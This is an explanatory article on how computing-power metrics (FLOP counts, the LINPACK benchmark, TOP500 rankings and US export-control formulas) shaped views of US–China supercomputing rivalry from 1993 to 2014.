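# How computing-power metrics shaped views of US–China rivalry in supercomputing and AI

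## What the speed of a supercomputer measures

A supercomputer is a very large computer that splits one calculation, such as a weather forecast or a simulated nuclear explosion, among thousands of processors. Since 1993 a small group of computer scientists has published the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the 500 fastest machines they know of. Governments, journalists and analysts in the United States and China have treated places on that list as evidence of national power. As the rivalry moved towards artificial intelligence, they also began to cite the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, the number of AI chips a country owns, and the speed of those chips on short, imprecise numbers. US officials have written some of these figures into export law and restricted sales of American technology to Chinese supercomputer centres.

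Most of these figures count additions and multiplications, or count chips according to how many of these operations they can do. They differ in the kind of number used, whether anyone timed the machine, and what other work it had to do at the same time.

### Operations and number formats

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Work is counted in FLOP, and speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A machine that sustains one petaflop/s (10^15 operations a second) for 1,000 seconds does 10^18 FLOP, and a machine a thousand times slower does the same work in eleven and a half days. Many writers use "flops" for both units, which makes them easy to confuse. Supercomputer rankings use the speed, while estimates of the computation needed to train an AI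 model use the total.

Precision is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. Fewer bits hold fewer digits but need smaller, simpler circuits, so a chip can usually do at least twice as many operations a second each time the number of bits is halved.

| Format | Bytes per number | Decimal digits, roughly | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 8 | 16 | Scientific simulation |
| FP32 | 4 | 7 | Graphics, some simulation |
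| FP16 | 2 | 3 | Training AI models |
| FP8 | 1 | 1 | Training and running AI models |
| FP4 | 0.5 | under 1 | Mostly running AI models |

An FP4 number can take at most sixteen values. That is too coarse for a long physical simulation, where rounding errors pile up, but AI models tolerate it well because their output depends on the combined effect of many imprecise numbers.

Supercomputer speeds conventionally refer to calculations in FP64, a 64-bit number format. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* counts only 64-bit additions and multiplications, and "exascale" means at least 10^18 of them a second. A speed given without its number format can therefore be very misleading. El Capitan, a machine at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reaches 1.8 exaflop/s in FP64 but 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a companion test that allows shorter formats, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). US export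 rules account for the format by multiplying a chip's rate by the bit length of its numbers, which gives a score called total processing performance.

### Peak and measured speed

Peak performance is a theoretical figure calculated from a machine's specifications. An Intel Itanium 2 processor ran at 1.5 billion cycles a second and could complete four operations in each, so its peak was 6 gigaflop/s (6 × 10^9 operations a second). A whole machine's peak is the sum of its processors' peaks. Manufacturers like to quote this figure, but it is an upper limit, and most programs run far slower.

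How far a computer falls short of its peak speed depends on the program. Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee introduced the LINPACK test, which the TOP500 uses to rank supercomputers, and co-edits the list. In *The LINPACK Benchmark*, Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet (2002) compared eight processors on a small set of 100 equations. A Pentium III with a peak of 750 megaflop/s reached 138, or 18 per cent of its peak. The most efficient of the eight, a Cray, reached 46 per cent.

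The gap between peak and LINPACK speed can change which country ranks first. In June 2026 the American machine El Capitan had a theoretical peak of 2,821 petaflop/s, 3 per cent higher than the 2,736 of LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen. On LINPACK, LineShine reached 2,198 petaflop/s and El Capitan 1,809, so LineShine took first place with a lead of about 22 per cent.

### Why moving numbers can cost more than adding them

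Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read and write its memory, often limits its actual speed. Suppose a chip can do a trillion FP64 operations a second and its memory delivers a trillion bytes a second. Each FP64 number takes eight bytes, so the memory delivers 125 billion numbers a second. If every operation needs one new number from memory, the chip runs at an eighth of its peak speed, and doubling its arithmetic circuits would not make it faster.

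Chips get around this by keeping a small amount of very fast memory, called cache, next to the arithmetic circuits. A program that uses the same numbers many times before fetching more from main memory can run close to peak. How close it gets therefore depends largely on how many operations it does for each number it fetches.

The links between processors impose a similar limit. A supercomputer consists of nodes, each with its own processors and memory, and each node holds a slice of the problem and sends results to the others. Dongarra and his co-authors ran one test on the same sixteen Pentium III processors over three kinds of network, and the speed changed with the network. On a simple Ethernet, all messages share one wire, which severely limits how far the test can scale, according to the *HPL Frequently Asked Questions* from Netlib, the online library that distributes the standard test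 program.

### LINPACK step by step

LINPACK began as a collection of programs for solving linear equations. An appendix to its 1979 users' guide listed how long each of 23 computers took to solve 100 equations, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. Dongarra and colleagues call the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". The modern version, High Performance LINPACK (HPL), runs across thousands of processors and lets the operator choose the problem size.

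The problem is a system of n equations in n unknowns, and it is dense, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. The program goes through it like this:

1. It fills an n-by-n matrix A with random FP64 numbers, one row for each equation, and a column b with the right-hand sides. It deals A out to the processors in small blocks, in rotation, so that all of them still have work near the end.
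2. It eliminates unknowns. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others, so that the first unknown drops out of them, then does the same with the second equation for the ones below it, and so on down. Before each round it looks for the largest remaining coefficient in the column and swaps that row to the top. This is pivoting, and it matters because dividing by a tiny coefficient would magnify the rounding errors.
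3. It solves from the bottom up. The last equation now has a single unknown. With that value in hand the equation above it has only one left, and the program works back to the top.
4. It generates A and b afresh, computes Ax − b, which would be zero for a perfect answer, and scales the error by the size of the problem and the precision of FP64. If the scaled error is too large the run does not count.
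5. It divides (2/3)n³ + 2n² operations by the time taken. The quotient is the LINPACK speed, which the TOP500 prints as Rmax beside the peak, Rpeak.

For the equations x + 2y = 5 and 4x + 2y = 14, pivoting puts the second equation on top because its coefficient of x is 4, which is larger than the first equation's 1. Subtracting a quarter of it from the other equation leaves 1.5y = 1.5, so y = 1 and x = 3.

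The formula in the last step comes from the elimination. Clearing the k-th unknown changes about (n − k)² coefficients, each with one multiplication and one subtraction. Summing 2(n − k)² over all the rounds gives roughly (2/3)n³. The remaining 2n² term is negligible for any large problem.

The operation count comes from the formula, whatever the program does, so TOP500 bans certain shortcuts. Strassen's method, for instance, multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the ordinary method, so a machine using it would finish sooner and its score would include operations it never performed. The rules also exclude solving in a lower-precision number format and then refining the answer.

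HPL clears unknowns in blocks rather than one at a time. According to Netlib's *HPL Algorithm*, one group of processors works through a panel of columns and sends it to the other processors, and then all of them update the rest of the matrix. Panels are usually 32 to 256 columns wide. The update is one big matrix multiplication, which reuses each number in cache many times and accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. LINPACK therefore suits machines with a lot of arithmetic power and fairly modest memory bandwidth.

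### Why operators choose the largest problem

Doubling n quadruples the data and multiplies the arithmetic by eight. On bigger problems, each processor therefore does more arithmetic for each number it fetches or sends, and the measured speed rises towards its limit. On a cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Dongarra and colleagues recorded 26 gigaflop/s at n = 5,000, 45 at 10,000, 61 at 25,000 and 67.5 at 53,000, all with the same 64 processors.

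So operators choose a matrix that nearly fills the memory. Netlib's rule of thumb is to give it about 80 per cent. Four nodes with 256 megabytes each could in principle hold a matrix of n = 11,585, but by that rule n = 10,000 is a sensible choice. If the matrix is too large, the machine starts moving data to disk and its speed drops sharply. On machines with accelerators (chips such as GPUs that pack in many simple arithmetic units), the limit may be the accelerators' own memory. Titan, an American machine that led the list in November 2012, had 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 6 gigabytes of GPU memory in each node, and its LINPACK run kept all the data in the GPU memory.

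TOP500 (2013) lists Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2013, at 33.86 petaflop/s, 62 per cent of its 54.90 petaflop/s peak. The problem size was n = 9,960,000, according to *TOP500 Nov2015* (2015), a copy of a later edition's full table.

- Operations: (2/3) × 9,960,000³ is about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The 2n² term adds about 2 × 10^14, less than a millionth of the total.
- Time: 6.6 × 10^20 divided by 33.86 × 10^15 a second is about 19,450 seconds, or 5.4 hours.
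- Memory: 9,960,000² numbers at 8 bytes each come to 794 terabytes, about 50 gigabytes for each of the machine's 16,000 nodes.

These numbers fit what Dongarra learned on a visit to China in May 2013, before the list came out. A run on about 90 per cent of the machine had used 50 gigabytes of memory per node and taken a little over five hours.

The five-hour run also tests a machine's stability, since 16,000 nodes have to keep working together until the calculation finishes. TOP500's *About* cites this as an advantage of LINPACK, because a ranking by peak speed would have included some new systems that were too unstable to complete the test.

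### What a LINPACK speed leaves out

Dongarra and Heroux (2013), in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, divide scientific computing into two patterns. Dense matrix arithmetic reads memory in order and reuses what it reads. In the second pattern, common in simulations of fluids, structures or climate, the program does little arithmetic on each number and jumps around memory to find the next one. LINPACK, which is used to rank the TOP500 list that Dongarra co-edits, tests only the dense pattern. Dongarra and Heroux argue that LINPACK rankings matched those of real applications well in the early 1990s but less well by 2013, and that designing for a high LINPACK score could lead to choices that were wrong for users.

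The size of the discrepancy depends on the comparison. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), written by the TOP500's editors, compares the top LINPACK speed of each year from 1993 to 2014 with the speed of that year's winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific computations. The winners averaged half the LINPACK figure and rarely fell below a quarter, and the paper concludes that LINPACK remains a reasonably close upper bound. But prize winners are among the most carefully tuned programs in the world, and many of them ran on a different machine from the one at the top of the list. On HPCG, a companion test that stresses memory and communication, Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 petaflop/s in 2014, under 2 per cent of its LINPACK speed (HPCG, 2014). An ordinary simulation would probably fall between these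 two results.

### How the TOP500 turns machines into national figures

Hans Meuer, a mathematician at the University of Mannheim, began publishing counts of supercomputers by manufacturer in 1986. By the early 1990s the counts were no longer meaningful, because they gave equal weight to machines of very different power. Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier decided on a fixed list of 500 machines, ranked by measured speed. They could not rely on manufacturers' own estimates, some of which were for machines that did not work or did not exist. They chose the LINPACK benchmark largely because results already existed for most of the machines they wanted to rank. The closest alternative, a set of tests from NASA, would have let them rank at most 40 per cent of them.

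The editors still publish the TOP500 list every June and November. Owners or manufacturers submit each machine's location, processors, memory and LINPACK result. The editors then pick a random sample of entries and ask to be put in touch with the sites. TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* also allows them to check results themselves and exclude any machine whose main purpose is a high ranking. They do not inspect every site and mostly rely on what submitters tell them.

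Submission to the TOP500 list is voluntary, and TOP500 says the list covers the most powerful systems "known to us". TechSpot (2026) reports that Chinese institutions largely stayed off the list from 2023 until LineShine appeared in June 2026. The list would be incomplete even without this withdrawal. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, calls it an important indicator that by no means covers the whole market. The list therefore shows the minimum number of machines a country has, and estimating how many more it has requires other evidence.

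Analysts draw three national figures from each edition: whether a country holds first place, how many of the 500 systems it has, and the total speed of those systems. A country can rank differently on each. In June 2013 China had the world's fastest machine but ranked second in both number of systems, with 66, and total speed, according to eWeek's *China’s Intel-Powered Tianhe-2 Now the World’s Fastest Supercomputer*. The United States had the second-fastest machine and ranked first on the other two measures.

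Total speed also depends far more on a few very large machines than system counts do. In June 2026 the slowest system on the list ran at 2.66 petaflop/s and LineShine at 2,198. A hundred machines at the slowest system's speed would have made up a fifth of the list but had a combined speed only about an eighth of LineShine's. LineShine accounted for nearly 12 per cent of the combined speed of all 500 systems.

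The TOP500's editors have complained that politicians treat a machine's rank as valid for every application, when it reflects only the ability to solve linear equations. Yet in the same text they defend using a single test as the easiest way to encourage competition between manufacturers, sites and countries. They consider this competition extremely important to the list's acceptance.

First place is evidence that one site had the money, parts and engineers to build a machine and keep it stable for hours. It is poor evidence of who made the parts, since Tianhe-2 ranked first with main processors from Intel. A count of systems reflects how widely a country has installed mid-sized machines and how many owners reported them. Total speed depends heavily on a few very fast machines. Since 1993, officials and journalists have drawn much bigger conclusions from these figures, about science and weapons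 and later about AI. What can a reader safely infer about a country from each figure, and does the answer change for training totals or chip counts?

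## 1993–2009: Speed as an export limit and as a national ranking

US officials wrote computing speed into export law two years before the first TOP500 list appeared. From August 1991, companies that wanted to sell powerful computers to countries such as China had to calculate each machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and needed a licence if it was above a set limit. Washington used this measure until 2006 and raised the limit almost a thousandfold in that time. In the same years the TOP500 became a public ranking of countries, and Japan's first place in 2002 caused the most alarm in the United States.

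### How the law scored a computer

The official name of the score was composite theoretical performance. It was a peak figure, so the exporter did not have to run any test. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) gives the method in three steps:

1. Find the rate of each arithmetic unit. For floating-point numbers this is the number of additions or multiplications a second, whichever is higher. A unit that handles only whole numbers gets a third of its addition rate.
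2. Multiply the rate by 1/3 + w/96, where w is the number of bits in each number. An FP64 operation therefore counts in full and an FP32 operation counts for two thirds.
3. Add the units together at a discount. The fastest counts in full, and every other unit that shares its memory counts for 75 per cent. If the units have separate memories but special high-speed links, the weight starts at 75 per cent and falls to 30 per cent for every unit after the 256th.

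If each processor scores 1,000 MTOPS, a machine with 32 of them sharing one memory scores 1,000 + 31 × 750, or 24,250. A machine with 1,000 of them on fast dedicated links scores about 353,000, roughly a third of the simple sum. But under the regulations, exporters were not to add up the scores of computers that communicated over an ordinary local network. Thirty-two single-processor computers on an office network therefore scored 1,000, the same as one.

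The second step also caused problems. A chip that did twice as many FP32 operations per second as FP64 operations scored a third higher when rated on FP32, and the law used the higher score. In the 1990s, makers of ordinary PC chips added circuits for short numbers to speed up sound and video, which raised the chips' MTOPS without making them faster at physics calculations.

### Seven increases in eight years

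The export limit for China rose seven times between 1994 and 2002. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace most of the changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the Congressional Research Service.

| Announced | Score above which a sale to China needed a licence (MTOPS) | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Legal definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Newer machines and wider uses |
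| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian | Limits should match the risk in each country |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian | Rapid technical change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Faster processors due on the mass market within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor machines due in early 2001 |
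| January 2001 | 85,000 | Rapid technical change |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers due in early 2002 |

The 1996 rules sorted countries into four groups. China was in the third, with Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan and about 45 others. Sales above the limit could go ahead with government approval, which officials usually gave. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China.

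The separate limits for military and civilian buyers worked only if officials could tell the two apart. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for the American firm Sun Microsystems reportedly sold a computer without a licence to an institute in Changsha that did weapons research for the Chinese army. The computer was returned to the United States that November, and the US government dropped the separate limits in 2000. Inspections in China were also unreliable. By January 2002 about 700 checks on exported computers were still outstanding, and a Commerce Department official testified that the Chinese government decided when they took place.

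In November 1997 Congress required the president to justify each further increase in the export limits by reporting whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the newly released machines could have, and how those uses would affect US security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nobody had done this kind of analysis for the 1996 limits. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the government had studied only nuclear weapons in any detail. That study, by the Department of Energy, concluded that high-performance computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other country's, especially under a ban on test explosions.

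GAO also described two series of computers that China was building for itself, Galaxy and Dawning, both based on US technology and both believed to have started at about 2,500 MTOPS. China had announced a speed of 13,000 MTOPS for the newest Galaxy, but US officials had not confirmed it. GAO judged that China, India and Russia were still well behind the United States, Japan and Europe.

The increases in the export limit from 2000 onwards were based on sales forecasts. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a 6,100 MTOPS chip that autumn and widely available eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001, so the White House set the limit slightly above that, at 28,000. Defense Department officials later told GAO that the market and the administration's view of what it could control had determined the 2002 limit.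 The limit is therefore a fair record of what American firms expected to sell in the next few months, but it gives little indication of how much computing power would have been dangerous in Chinese hands.

### Linked computers and the auditors' objections

By 2000 a buyer could get round the limit by linking many small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective for this reason. Builders had already assembled clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the new limit. One research centre in India, which was in the same export-control group as China, had a cluster. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". The president's reports to Congress discussed clustering but did not mention that clusters had passed the limit.

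GAO also complained that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that a government-sponsored study had found running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. It added that MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between processors and memory, so two machines with the same score could perform quite differently.

The measure was hard to replace. Commerce's technical advisers considered using LINPACK, but its results vary with the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the customer will install. Some industry representatives expected designers to find ways round any fixed test. Other experts proposed requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the TOP500, since the list used a public test and its entry threshold rose as computers got faster. The government adopted neither idea.

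The increase to 190,000 MTOPS brought a second critical audit. The president's report predicted that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys made one (*Export Controls*, 2002). Some of the others said there was no software or market for such a machine. Commerce had relied on what the industry told it and had not formally studied foreign suppliers. Defense Department data showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the US military's own computing needs.

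The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but argued that they did not matter, because clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control. GAO replied by citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. GAO also argued that the new limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build.

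This seems to conflict with GAO's 2000 finding that clusters made the limit ineffective, but both can be true if a cluster's relative performance depends on the problem. A cluster can match a large machine on a problem that splits into nearly independent pieces and still fall far behind when its processors have to exchange results constantly. The Livermore analysts thought that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Export controls could still have slowed some Chinese users whose problems required constant exchange, but officials could not identify those users from a single MTOPS figure.

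### Adjusted peak performance

The new formula came from a panel of government and industry experts that met in 2004, partly in response to GAO's criticism. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, and the members agreed to it in December 2005. It took effect in the United States on 24 April 2006.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons for replacing the old formula. The old formula overstated the scientific computing power of ordinary chips by up to a factor of two because it counted operations on short numbers. It also did not distinguish clusters of cheap processors from vector machines, whose processors apply one instruction to a long column of numbers at once. Vector machines were rare, expensive and particularly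 good at some of the calculations that mattered for national security.

Adjusted peak performance counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the operations per clock cycle by the clock rate and then by a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The score is the sum over all the processors, in weighted teraflops (a teraflop/s is 10^12 operations a second). The weights roughly estimate how much of its peak each type of machine reaches on real programs, and officials considered LINPACK results when choosing them. A chip that cannot do FP64 arithmetic scores zero. US officials reversed that choice when they wrote rules for AI chips from 2022.

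The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through several machines. One uses AMD Opteron processors that run at 2.6 billion cycles a second and do two FP64 operations in each:

- One processor: 2.6 × 2 = 5.2 gigaflop/s, and 5.2 × 0.3 = 1.56 weighted gigaflops, or 0.00156 weighted teraflops.
- A Cray XT3, which joins 1,024 of them with Cray's own high-speed network: 0.00156 × 1,024 = 1.6 weighted teraflops.
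- A cluster of four-processor computers on an Ethernet network: 0.00156 × 4 = 0.00624 weighted teraflops, however many computers it contains.

The limit for China was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so the Cray, with 1,024 processors and a peak of 5.3 teraflop/s, needed a licence. A cluster of 256 four-processor computers with the same processor count and peak speed scored less than a hundredth of the limit, because the new formula kept the old exemption for ordinary networks. By then the exemption was deliberate, since officials had given up on controlling clusters and wanted the rules to catch only specialised machines. It took about 480 Opterons on Cray's network to reach the limit, but only 47 of the vector processors in the Cray X1E.

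In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 0.75 figure partly by pointing to Chinese clusters of ordinary processors that were already on the TOP500. These entries were an argument for looser controls, because there was little point in refusing to sell China computers equivalent to those it could build from parts on open sale.

### Japan's Earth Simulator and the "Computenik"

Japanese machines ranked first in six of the first eight editions of the TOP500, from 1993 to 1996, and American machines led from 1997. In April 2002 Jack Dongarra, the list's co-editor, reported that a new Japanese machine had far outperformed the leader. The Earth Simulator, built by NEC for climate and earthquake research, reached 35.86 teraflop/s on LINPACK, or 87.5 per cent of its 40.96 teraflop/s peak, according to its operators' paper *The Current Status of the Earth Simulator*. The previous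 leader, IBM's ASCI White at Lawrence Livermore, had reached about 7.2 teraflop/s.

"In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands," Dongarra told the New York Times in a remark that The Tribune (2002) reprinted, alluding to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Several American computer scientists told the newspaper that US research and spending had grown complacent, according to a copy of the article on the Interesting People mailing list. CBS News' *Supercomputer Shatters Speed Mark* reported that the machine had the power of the 20 fastest US computers combined and cost $350 million to $400 million.

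Some of the coverage was more careful. Hans Meuer of the TOP500 called the Earth Simulator about five times faster than ASCI White "if we take the best linpack performance as a yardstick". MIT Technology Review pointed out that Japan had wanted to understand the climate, not to take bragging rights from the United States. IBM already had a Department of Energy contract for two machines that would be two to nine times as fast as the Earth Simulator, though they would not be finished until 2005.

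The Earth Simulator's lead over ASCI White was probably larger on the work the Japanese machine was built for than the fivefold lead LINPACK showed. It used vector processors with fast memory, and a simulation of the global atmosphere ran on it at 26.58 teraflop/s, 65 per cent of peak. The weights that US officials adopted four years later also suggest a larger lead. They would have given the Earth Simulator 36.9 weighted teraflops, ten times the 3.7 for ASCI White, which had a peak of 12.3 teraflop/s and no vector processors.

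### What the National Research Council found missing

The alarm led to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a large study by a committee of experts advising the US government. It described the United States as a leader in supercomputing since the field began and did not conclude that the country had fallen behind. It also noted that much of the software on the Earth Simulator came from American research. Japan had improved vector machines, while American builders had learned to make large computers from mass-produced parts.

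The committee found that LINPACK needs neither high memory bandwidth nor fast links across the whole machine, so clusters of ordinary processors, which made up most of the TOP500, do well on it. Many other important programs need one or both. Faster memory connections required custom processors, and faster links across the machine required custom networks. The committee expected this problem to grow because processor speed was rising much faster than memory speed.

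A country could therefore rank high on the TOP500 and still lack machines for some of its most demanding work. The committee thought the market would not supply these machines, since the government was almost the only buyer of custom supercomputers and its funding had been erratic. It recommended that the agencies that depended on supercomputing plan and pay for it together, and make sure that the United States kept several strong domestic suppliers.

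IBM's BlueGene/L took first place from the Earth Simulator in November 2004, and American machines stayed there for the rest of the decade. In *Current State of HPC in the United States* (2010), Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory credited the committee's recommendations and a parallel government plan with the strong position the United States had reached by then. He called the Earth Simulator, which had caused the alarm, a "Black Swan", a one-time event. China worried him more, because it had invested steadily for ten years and had overtaken Japan in installed supercomputing power in November 2009.

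## 2010–2014: China takes first place and Washington debates what it means

In November 2010, a year after China passed Japan in installed supercomputing power, a Chinese machine took first place on the TOP500 list. Tianhe-1A, which China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designed for a national centre in Tianjin, reached 2.57 petaflop/s on LINPACK. The previous leader, Jaguar at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had reached 1.76. Another Chinese machine, Nebulae in Shenzhen, came third with 1.27.

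Tianhe-1A used American chips for its calculations. TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010* lists 14,336 Intel Xeon processors and 7,168 Nvidia GPUs. NUDT developed the network that joined them, which moved data about twice as fast as common commercial networks. The US export formula of 2006 counted a cluster as one machine only if it had a fast, specialised network of this kind.

The United States still led by a wide margin on the other national measures. TOP500 counted 274 American systems, down from 282 six months earlier, and 41 Chinese ones, up from 24. Its press announcement, *China Grabs Supercomputing Leadership Spot in Latest Ranking* (2010), put the totals at 275 and 42. Of the 50 fastest machines, 25 were American and five were Chinese. Tianhe-1A supplied about 6 per cent of the combined speed of all 500 systems.

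China held first place for one list. The table draws on *Toward a New (Another) Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, a set of slides by Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux that shows the leading systems and how long each took to finish the test.

| Lists | Leader | Country | LINPACK (petaflop/s) | Test run (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2009 – June 2010 | Jaguar | United States | 1.76 | 17.3 |
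| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.57 | 3.4 |
| June – Nov 2011 | K computer | Japan | 10.51 | 29.5 |
| June 2012 | Sequoia | United States | 16.32 | 23.1 |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | United States | 17.59 | 0.9 |
| June 2013 – Nov 2014 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.86 | 5.4 |

Laboratories had planned each new top-ranked machine well in advance. *Supercomputer Battle Between U.S., China Heats Up* (Eddy, 2010) reported that when the November 2010 list came out, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore were already planning machines of 20 petaflop/s each for 2012. Those plans match Titan and Sequoia. The United States had been in much the same position in 2002, when it lost first place to Japan but already had two faster machines under contract.

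### The "Sputnik moment"

American coverage of the new list revived the comparison with Sputnik that Dongarra had made about the Earth Simulator. Eddy wondered whether a "Cold War-style competition" was beginning. Obama (2010) said in a speech at a North Carolina community college on 6 December 2010 that China had the fastest trains and the fastest supercomputer in the world, and that "our generation's Sputnik moment is back".

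The supercomputer ranking was one of many that Obama cited. He also said that the United States had fallen to ninth in the share of young people with college degrees and 27th in the share of degrees that were in science and engineering. He wanted the country to spend 3 per cent of its GDP on research and development. In the State of the Union address the following month, Obama (2011, *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*) again mentioned the world's fastest computer, this time alongside the world's largest private solar research facility. He promised a budget with more money for biomedical research, information technology and especially clean energy.

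Neither the solar facility nor the computer was purely Chinese. Obama had said in December that an American company owned the solar facility, but in both speeches he credited the computer to China without mentioning its American processors. The computer was reasonable evidence that China was willing to spend heavily on science, but much weaker evidence that American technology had fallen behind. The Los Angeles Times' *Will Obama's 'Sputnik moment' fly?* (2011) called the appeal potentially powerful, aimed at "both pride and fear".

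### The science council's warning

Ten days after the North Carolina speech, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued against chasing the LINPACK ranking. In *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), its review of federal computing research, the council wrote that "a single-minded focus on maintaining clear superiority in terms of FLOPS count" was probably not in the national interest. It did not recommend ignoring the ranking altogether, because it thought it would be imprudent to fall far behind on tests with practical significance.

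The council feared that buying the fastest machine of the day, which is very expensive, would crowd out the basic research that might let the United States "leapfrog" its rivals. David Shaw, who co-chaired the working group, called the contest for first place an expensive arms race, according to insideHPC, a trade publication. Shaw and a colleague also said that finishing first did not guarantee a particularly useful machine, according to the Computing Research Association's *PCAST Finds IT R&D Critical to U.S. Competitiveness* (2011).

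The council expected policymakers to want a replacement for the FLOP count, perhaps two or three fixed figures for comparing countries, and it advised against that too. The government now had more kinds of important computing tasks, and different parts of the machine limited different tasks. Some needed fast arithmetic, others needed fast links between processors, and others searched huge networks of non-numerical data. The figures worth tracking included memory bandwidth, power consumption, the time between failures and the time needed to write programs. The council also observed that the data centres of companies such as Google and Amazon were, by some important measures, already more powerful in total than the fastest scientific supercomputers, though comparisons between national laboratories left out that capacity.

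This advice was better suited to buying computers than to judging a rival. A laboratory can test a proposed machine on its own programs, but an American official in 2010 could not do that with a machine in Tianjin. LINPACK speed was one of the few figures available for both countries, and the council did not offer an alternative that an official could look up.

William Gropp, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who helped draft the document, proposed judging machines by "sustained performance", their ability to compute effectively on a wide range of problems. In *High-performance computing in the PCAST Report*, Gropp (2011) wrote that machines designed only to top the list would not give scientists the tools they needed. He was a principal investigator on Blue Waters, a large machine that Illinois had commissioned to meet the sustained-performance standard. According to The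 Register's *What should replace Linpack for ranking supercomputers?* (2013), the university refused to run LINPACK on it, so at least one big American machine of these years was missing from the list by choice.

### Had China overtaken the United States?

In February 2011 the Commonwealth Club, a public forum in San Francisco, put this question to Dona Crawford, who ran computing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. She said the answer was yes by the TOP500 ranking, but argued that the ranking was the wrong measure and that the real answer was no. The laboratory's *Dona Crawford addresses China's rise as supercomputing power* (2011) gives the full text of her talk.

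Crawford compared the two countries' computing ecosystems, her term for everything that makes the hardware usable, from mathematical models and algorithms to software, networks and storage. The United States had been building its ecosystem for six decades and China for one. She pointed out that American companies had made 90 per cent of the systems on the list and that American machines had held first place in 24 of its 36 editions.

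In the early 1990s, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground, the weapons laboratories, including Crawford's, estimated that they would need 100 teraflop/s to simulate a whole weapon in a month at the resolution they wanted. No computer could then reach even one teraflop/s. The laboratories built towards 100 because of that calculation, and Crawford said they would have done so regardless of the TOP500 rankings.

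Some of her evidence was weak. To support her claim that the United States was the "undisputed" leader in February 2011, she cited two studies from 2004 and 2006, one of which was *Getting Up to Speed*, the National Research Council study that followed the Earth Simulator. Both predated China's rise on the list by years, so they could not show whether China had caught up. The manufacturers' share is more convincing because it covers the same list that had prompted the question.

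Crawford still thought Americans had reason to worry, mostly because of China's plans. A Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher had described a budget of $2 billion for the next five-year plan, which was to produce at least one machine of 100 petaflop/s. The plan after that aimed for one to ten exaflop/s by 2020, and China meant to use its own processors. The United States had no funded plan for an exascale machine. The timing mattered because processor clock rates had stopped rising, so designers were adding cores instead, and programs would have to divide their work among millions of them. A country that learned to write such programs first could overtake one with decades of older software.

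Crawford was also arguing for her own budget, since Livermore would be one of the main users of any exascale programme. But her forecast relied on China's published intentions, which were better evidence about the coming decade than one machine's rank.

### Tianhe-2

China returned to first place in June 2013, two years before observers expected its next large machine. Tianhe-2, also designed by NUDT, reached 33.86 petaflop/s on LINPACK, nearly twice the speed of Titan. In November 2014 it led the list for the fourth time in a row, according to TOP500 (2014).

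TOP500 quoted Dongarra, who had toured the site, as saying that most of the machine's features came from China and that Intel supplied only "the main compute part". NUDT made the network, the operating system, programming tools and 4,096 processors for the front end, where users prepare and submit their work.

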